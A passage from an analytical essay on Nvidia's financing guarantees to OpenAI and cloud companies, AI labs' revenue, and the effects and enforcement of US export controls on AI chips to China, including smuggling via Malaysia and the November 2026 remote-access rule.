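Nvidia's largest guarantee came after Goldberg's note. In September 2025 the company signed a letter of intent to put up to $100 billion into OpenAI's data centres, but by February 2026 Huang was saying this was "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). In July the press reported a different plan, in which Nvidia would guarantee $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a data centre. In August Nvidia announced a guarantee of $105 billion. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) cites reports that Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, had insisted on the lower figure. In return for the guarantee, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment at the site, in Ohio, so Nvidia is taking on OpenAI's credit risk partly to keep its rivals' chips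 out.

Together with $3.5 billion of support for cloud companies' land, power and buildings, this brought Nvidia's guarantees to $108.5 billion. By November the maximum had risen to $118 billion, though Nvidia had paid nothing as of 25 October, according to EconoTimes's *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The exposure grows as construction proceeds. Kress said in November that the OpenAI guarantee applies only once the financing, land, power and purchase of computing equipment are under way, so Nvidia would owe nothing under it if the project stalled earlier. The guarantee also ends if the company on the other side of the deal obtains a credit rating, according to Cape Fear Advisors's *NVIDIA, the Circle at Rest* (2026). Nvidia can therefore shed the risk if the project does well, but probably not if it struggles.

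Nvidia could afford to pay the full $118 billion. Its operating profit was $77.5 billion in the October quarter, so the payment would take less than five months' profit. As in the invented example, the lost orders would hurt Nvidia more. Thoelcke reported that its management expects AI labs that rely on its balance sheet to provide "roughly a quarter of our business next year". At the October quarter's rate of sales, that would be about $116 billion a year, close to the guarantee ceiling.

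Customers were also taking longer to pay Nvidia, an average of 60 days, up from 45. At the July quarter's rate of sales, that left them owing about $16 billion more than if they had still paid in 45 days. Some customers may be short of cash, or Nvidia may have offered large buyers longer terms or shipped more chips towards the end of the quarter.

After a series of AI deals worth $750 billion, the cost of insuring Nvidia's debt against default reached a record 0.82% a year in July 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record*. At that rate, insuring $10 million of debt cost $82,000 a year, which suggests investors saw more risk but still thought a default very unlikely.

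Huang called the criticism of circular financing "ridiculous". Kress acknowledged that some people would use the term, and in November she said that Nvidia would look hard at which companies it helped. Her conditions are a better answer than Huang's dismissal because they limit what Nvidia can lose, but they don't show that the customers could have bought as much without Nvidia's help.

The investor Steve Eisman argued that Nvidia's stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave had created a "virtual holding company" that would break up without Huang, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Jensen Huang's Resignation Ends the AI Trade as One Block* (2026). Huang returned three days later, but the three companies, all Nvidia customers, still depended on it.

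### Whether AI can pay for the data centres

Ben Thompson believes that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, such as writing and testing a program, have made demand for computing power durable. In his Stratechery essay "Agents Over Bubbles", he argues that agents change both how AI uses computing power and who will use it, and are so compelling that he no longer believes there is a bubble. A chatbot works only when somebody asks it a question, so people's free time limits its use. An agent may run a model hundreds of times for a single request and keep working overnight. Businesses may also pay much more for finished work than for answers. Agents are the kind of unforeseen advance that Goldberg had named as a risk to his rating.

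AI labs' revenue supports Thompson's view. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of only $567 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Goldberg's claim that returns were thin was reasonable in 2025, but it no longer fits Anthropic, whose revenue covers nearly all of its operating costs. It is less clear whether Anthropic's customers earn more from AI than they pay for it.

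Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion in future years, roughly 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Eisman stressed that its quarterly growth had slowed from 145% to 45%. The slowdown alone is no cause for alarm, since revenue would still more than quadruple in a year at that pace. But Anthropic needs to keep growing fast to meet its commitments out of revenue.

OpenAI's position is more worrying. In November 2025 Goldberg called it "essentially a startup" that was burning cash while planning to spend a trillion dollars in five years, and he doubted that Nvidia could rely on it. A year later, news that OpenAI's revenue had stalled helped set off the December sell-off in technology shares. Demand for AI may not have weakened, since OpenAI's customers may be moving to Anthropic. But that shift would not fully protect Nvidia, because Anthropic also uses custom chips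 from Broadcom, and Nvidia's largest guarantee is for OpenAI's data centre.

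## China's chip industry and the effect of US export controls

Nvidia would depend less on its American customers if it could still sell freely in China, which once provided as much as 20% of its data-centre revenue, according to The Daily Upside. In May 2026, Nvidia assumed no data-centre sales in China in its forecast for the next quarter. Goldberg doubts that the export controls have a clear aim and fears that they will leave American chip companies with stronger Chinese rivals.

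### What the controls are for

In 2022, after Washington stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China, Goldberg asked in *US-China semiconductor battle* what the US government hoped to achieve. His best guess was that it wanted to keep the newest technology from the Chinese military, but he thought it might also want to cripple China's whole chip industry. He saw no sign that officials had settled on an end goal.

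The choice matters because a control can serve one aim and harm another. A ban on selling AI chips slows Chinese AI developers, but it also gives Chinese chip designers customers they could not have won from Nvidia. A ban on selling chipmaking machines holds those designers back, because Chinese foundries then struggle to manufacture the designers' best chips, but American toolmakers lose sales. Neither ban gives the United States a secure supply of its own chips. Goldberg told ChinaTalk in April 2025 that the government could simply give Intel $50 billion to achieve that.

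The Biden administration did state an aim in 2022, when Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the US had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. It had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead. The new aim has no stopping point, since a lead can always be larger. In that October's ChinaTalk discussion, Martin Chorzempa noted that the new rules set limits at levels Chinese firms had already reached, so they would push the industry back as well as slow it down. Goldberg replied that this amounted to an economic cold war, which would hurt Alibaba and Tencent as well as missile designers.

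Goldberg's complaint fits the Trump administration better. The administration agreed to H200 sales in China for a share of the proceeds, then eleven months later moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rental rule. Within days of the rule's release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's exports to China needed no further restrictions (Associated Press, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). The two policies are compatible if the purpose is to sell China older chips and deny it the best ones. But taking a share of the proceeds does not make a dangerous export safer, so raising money was evidently an aim too.

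### How far behind Chinese chipmaking is

In October 2022 Goldberg said China had spent more than $100 billion on chips in a decade, but SMIC was as far behind TSMC as ever. He suspected that some Chinese laboratory could already make very advanced chips, but that it produced perhaps one wafer (the silicon disc from which chips are cut) a day, whereas a commercial plant makes 30,000 a month. He saw a reasonable case for letting China waste another $200 billion.

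Doug O'Laughlin, who writes the chip newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, disagreed. He pointed to YMTC, a Chinese memory maker whose plans were as good as its Western rivals', and argued that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had all caught up after years of subsidised losses. He also thought SMIC would have narrowed the gap without US interference. Goldberg accepted the history but thought the last step, from follower to leader, was much harder.

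O'Laughlin's warning soon looked sound. In 2023 Huawei returned to the high-end phone market with a processor that Goldberg judged close to the 7-nanometre class. Chipmakers name their manufacturing processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes, and Chorzempa had put China's level at 14 to 16 a year earlier. Goldberg told Jiwei that he had learned never to underestimate Huawei, though he expected each further step to be harder and more expensive.

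By April 2025, Goldberg thought China was still several years behind the leading edge. Huawei relied heavily on TSMC and kept finding new ways to get its wafers, which Goldberg compared to whack-a-mole. China had 20 to 30 GPU companies, none of them exceptional yet but all improving. It was much stronger in trailing-edge chips and in analog chips, which handle signals such as voltage and sound in cars and machinery. About 500 Chinese companies competed in these areas.

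Goldberg's best forecast from 2022 was that the Chinese military would buy advanced chips on the open market through dozens of shell companies, because the supply chain was so porous. Huawei used the same method to get its chips from TSMC.

### The import-substitution argument

Goldberg's main objection to shutting American suppliers out of China is that Chinese products will replace theirs for good. The argument has four steps:

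1. When a control or a tariff shuts out an American supplier, its Chinese customers need another source.
2. Chinese firms can make a good enough replacement.
3. The new revenue pays for research, so their products improve.
4. By the time the barrier comes down, they are too well established for the American supplier to win the market back.

In 2022, Goldberg wrote that every Chinese company buying American parts, even those with no military ties, was looking for alternatives as a sensible precaution. He called the US export ban a major boost for Biren, a Chinese GPU designer, and expected it to increase interest in open-source alternatives to CUDA. But he thought the effects would appear first in industrial and car chips, because Chinese firms were most competitive there.

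Goldberg returned to those chips in 2025 while discussing tariffs. China's counter-tariffs had made Texas Instruments and Analog Devices products much more expensive there, just as Chinese firms were adding a lot of capacity. He thought this would bring several of the Chinese firms up to world standard about five years early. Texas Instruments had spent some $10 billion on cheaper production and would probably cope, but he was worried about Analog Devices, ON Semiconductor and their European competitors.

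The argument is strong for analog chips, which Chinese firms can make with older equipment. Even so, Goldberg put the domestic share of China's chip purchases in single digits, growing by about one percentage point a year. He expected the tariffs to speed up that growth.

He applied the same reasoning to AI chips, where the barrier was an export control. He told ChinaTalk that a vacuum in the market would draw in Chinese competitors and that nobody would be able to dislodge them. That August, Nvidia left H20 sales to China out of its forecast. "The longer this takes, the more entrenched domestic PRC alternatives become," Goldberg wrote, according to Reuters.

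### Whether Chinese AI chips can fill the gap

AI chips need leading-edge manufacturing and high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind that sits beside the processor. The United States restricts China's access to both, so Chinese firms cannot simply make more AI chips to meet demand.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in April 2025 how much Huawei could supply. Huawei had used shell companies to buy more than two million dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, from TSMC. It had also stockpiled over a year's worth of memory. IFP thought this was enough to make about a million Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's best chip. For inference, the 910C had about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, while the H20 was 20% faster than the H100. Two 910Cs therefore matched about one H20, and the whole stockpile was equivalent to about 500,000 H20s. ByteDance,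 Alibaba and Tencent had just ordered 1.3 million H20s.

Huawei can partly make up for weaker chips by wiring more of them together. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, said in 2025 that Huawei's newest server rack was approaching Nvidia's Blackwell systems and suited China, where power use is less of a concern. But using more chips in each system also depletes a limited stock faster.

Local firms seem to have filled the gap left by Nvidia, judging by its falling share of the Chinese market. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said that share had dropped from nearly 95% before the controls to 50%, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Trying to ‘Best Serve’ Chinese Market Despite US Export Controls*. Later that year he put it at zero. In May 2026 he said that Nvidia had conceded the market and that Huawei and others were doing well, as Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* (2026)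 reported. The money has clearly reached some Chinese chip designers. Fortune (2025) reported that revenue at one of them, Cambricon, had surged 4,300%, though it must have started from a tiny base.

Huang wants Washington to lift the controls, so he has a reason to stress what Nvidia has lost. More importantly, market share measures who sells the chips, not whether buyers get enough of them. Huawei and its peers could have the whole market and still meet only half the demand.

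Chinese buyers' behavior is better evidence. Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimate in *No Red Flags* (2026) that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, have ended up in China. Other Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia. Some may do so because their programmers prefer CUDA, but Chinese companies would be unlikely to go to this trouble and expense if Huawei could supply all they needed. Goldberg's second step therefore holds only partly for AI chips. The limits on manufacturing and memory weaken his argument, especially when officials enforce them.

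The fourth step, permanent loss, is harder to judge because Beijing now keeps Nvidia out as well. By May 2026 Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers for the H200, but nobody had confirmed a delivery. Trump said China had chosen not to buy because "they want to develop their own", according to *Nvidia’s post-earnings gains may hinge on sales to China*. Webull has since relayed reports that ByteDance and Tencent are receiving some H200s, but a Wedbush analyst expected these deliveries to help Nvidia only minimally.

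Goldberg was right that Nvidia would not automatically regain its Chinese customers when Washington eased its export controls. But satisfaction with Huawei's chips was not the reason they stayed away, and Beijing could let them return. Beijing might also have favoured local chips even without US controls. Bill Reinsch, a trade specialist at CSIS, told Goldberg in 2025 that China had been moving towards local chips for a decade and that the controls had only sped up the shift.

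The restrictions also cost Nvidia less than the value of the lost orders. Nvidia warned in 2025 that they had cut its forecast for a single quarter by $8 billion, partly because it was left with H20s made for China. But IFP argued that when Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, it can use the production capacity freed from China to supply other buyers. Before the May 2026 results, Goldberg said Nvidia faced a "serious supply constraint".

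### A thousand inspectors

Goldberg has reservations about export controls, but when asked for a policy in April 2025, he proposed giving BIS and the Commerce Department a thousand inspectors to enforce the existing rules. He wanted some of them to look into the Malaysian companies that were suddenly building huge data centres.

Goldberg argues that once a control exists, Chinese customers start looking for local suppliers whether or not it works. If smugglers can get around it, the United States pushes customers toward Chinese suppliers and gains little in return. Better enforcement would at least produce the delay the policy is meant to achieve. In 2022 he described the controls as a ten-year window, which he wanted the United States to use to develop new technology.

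Reinsch agreed about the staff but didn't expect Congress to pay for them. He and others had lobbied for a larger budget and received sympathy but no money. He also thought people judged controls by the wrong standard. If a country needs 100,000 centrifuges for a nuclear programme, enforcers who aim for zero are bound to fail. They may still hold the country to 25,000, at five times the price, and make three years of work take ten.

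By Reinsch's standard, the smuggling Goldberg predicted does not prove that the controls have failed. Chinese developers got many Nvidia chips, but later, at greater expense and in smaller numbers than they would have in an open market. IFP quoted the head of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, as saying that its problem was chip bans and had never been money. But Reinsch's standard leaves out Goldberg's worry about the third step, because some of the extra money Chinese buyers spend goes to Huawei.

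Schneider objected to the timing of the H20 ban. He said it had taken too long and left open both Huawei's route to TSMC and gaps in the rules on chipmaking equipment. The government had therefore removed Huawei's main competitor while Huawei could still get supplies. His criticism suggests that import substitution is less likely to work if officials restrict equipment, foundries and memory before they ban finished chips, because Chinese firms then can't easily make replacements.

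IFP wanted stricter rules and better enforcement. BIS had written its limits when training mattered most, but developers had since begun using inference to improve their models, and the H20 was very good at inference. IFP also argued that the pending orders probably broke an existing rule against supplying Chinese supercomputers. To comply, the buyers would have had to spread their chips over about 500 data centres.

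IFP proposed catching smugglers by having chips report roughly where they are. A trusted server can time a chip's reply, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. This could do some of the work of Goldberg's inspectors and would expose a chip that had moved from Malaysia to China, but not a Chinese company using a chip that had stayed in Malaysia.

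### Megaspeed, Super Micro and the November rule

Goldberg was right to single out Malaysia. On 23 November 2026 BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that one of them, Speedmatrix, had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven would divert chips but did not state that any had done so. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

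The case also suggests that inspectors are not enough. American and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed in June 2025, according to a timeline in AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026), a machine-written summary. The visit came two months after Goldberg's proposal, but BIS took another 17 months to list the company. Either the evidence was hard to gather or officials were slow to act on it.

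In 2026, prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, and two others connected to the company with conspiring to bring Nvidia's advanced chips to China, MarketWatch reported. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and one of the others pleaded guilty. Nobody accused Nvidia of wrongdoing in the case.

Nanos and colleagues think such cases are a small part of the trade. China reports 75 times more imports of Taiwanese servers by value than Taiwan reports sending there. Some of the difference is innocent, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first ships them. The figures also include ordinary servers that anyone may sell. But the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. Large-scale smuggling is therefore likely, though the prices don't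 show which chips were inside.

Renting was different because much of it was legal. Parekh (2026), in *Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, argues that the US government largely chose the system that let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips in Malaysia. An inspector who found Alibaba's models running in Johor might have had no violation to report. Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), calls the November rule's claims about the legality of past arrangements contestable. Goldberg's remedy fell short on renting, and IFP was right that the rules themselves had to change.

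The rule limits data centres that serve Chinese companies to 12 million units of processing performance, a US government measure, which about 760 of Nvidia's H100s would reach. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is American. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, so Chinese internet companies may keep some of the computing capacity they rent.

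Lenders reacted before the rule came out. By 13 November they had held up about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres, bankers told Teoh (2026) in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. By the end of the month, four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays or extra reviews, though nobody had reported a cancellation, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) reported that banks increasingly want to see an export licence before they release money for chips. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, that up to half of the region's signed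 future capacity might never be built.

Banks and suppliers have done within weeks some of the work Goldberg wanted a thousand inspectors to do, because they stand to lose money if a customer turns out to be Chinese. They are less suited to tracing who owns a shell company, so BIS still needs investigators. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. If BIS refuses, the Chinese companies will need other chips, and Huawei will have more customers than ever but will face the same limits on what it can make.
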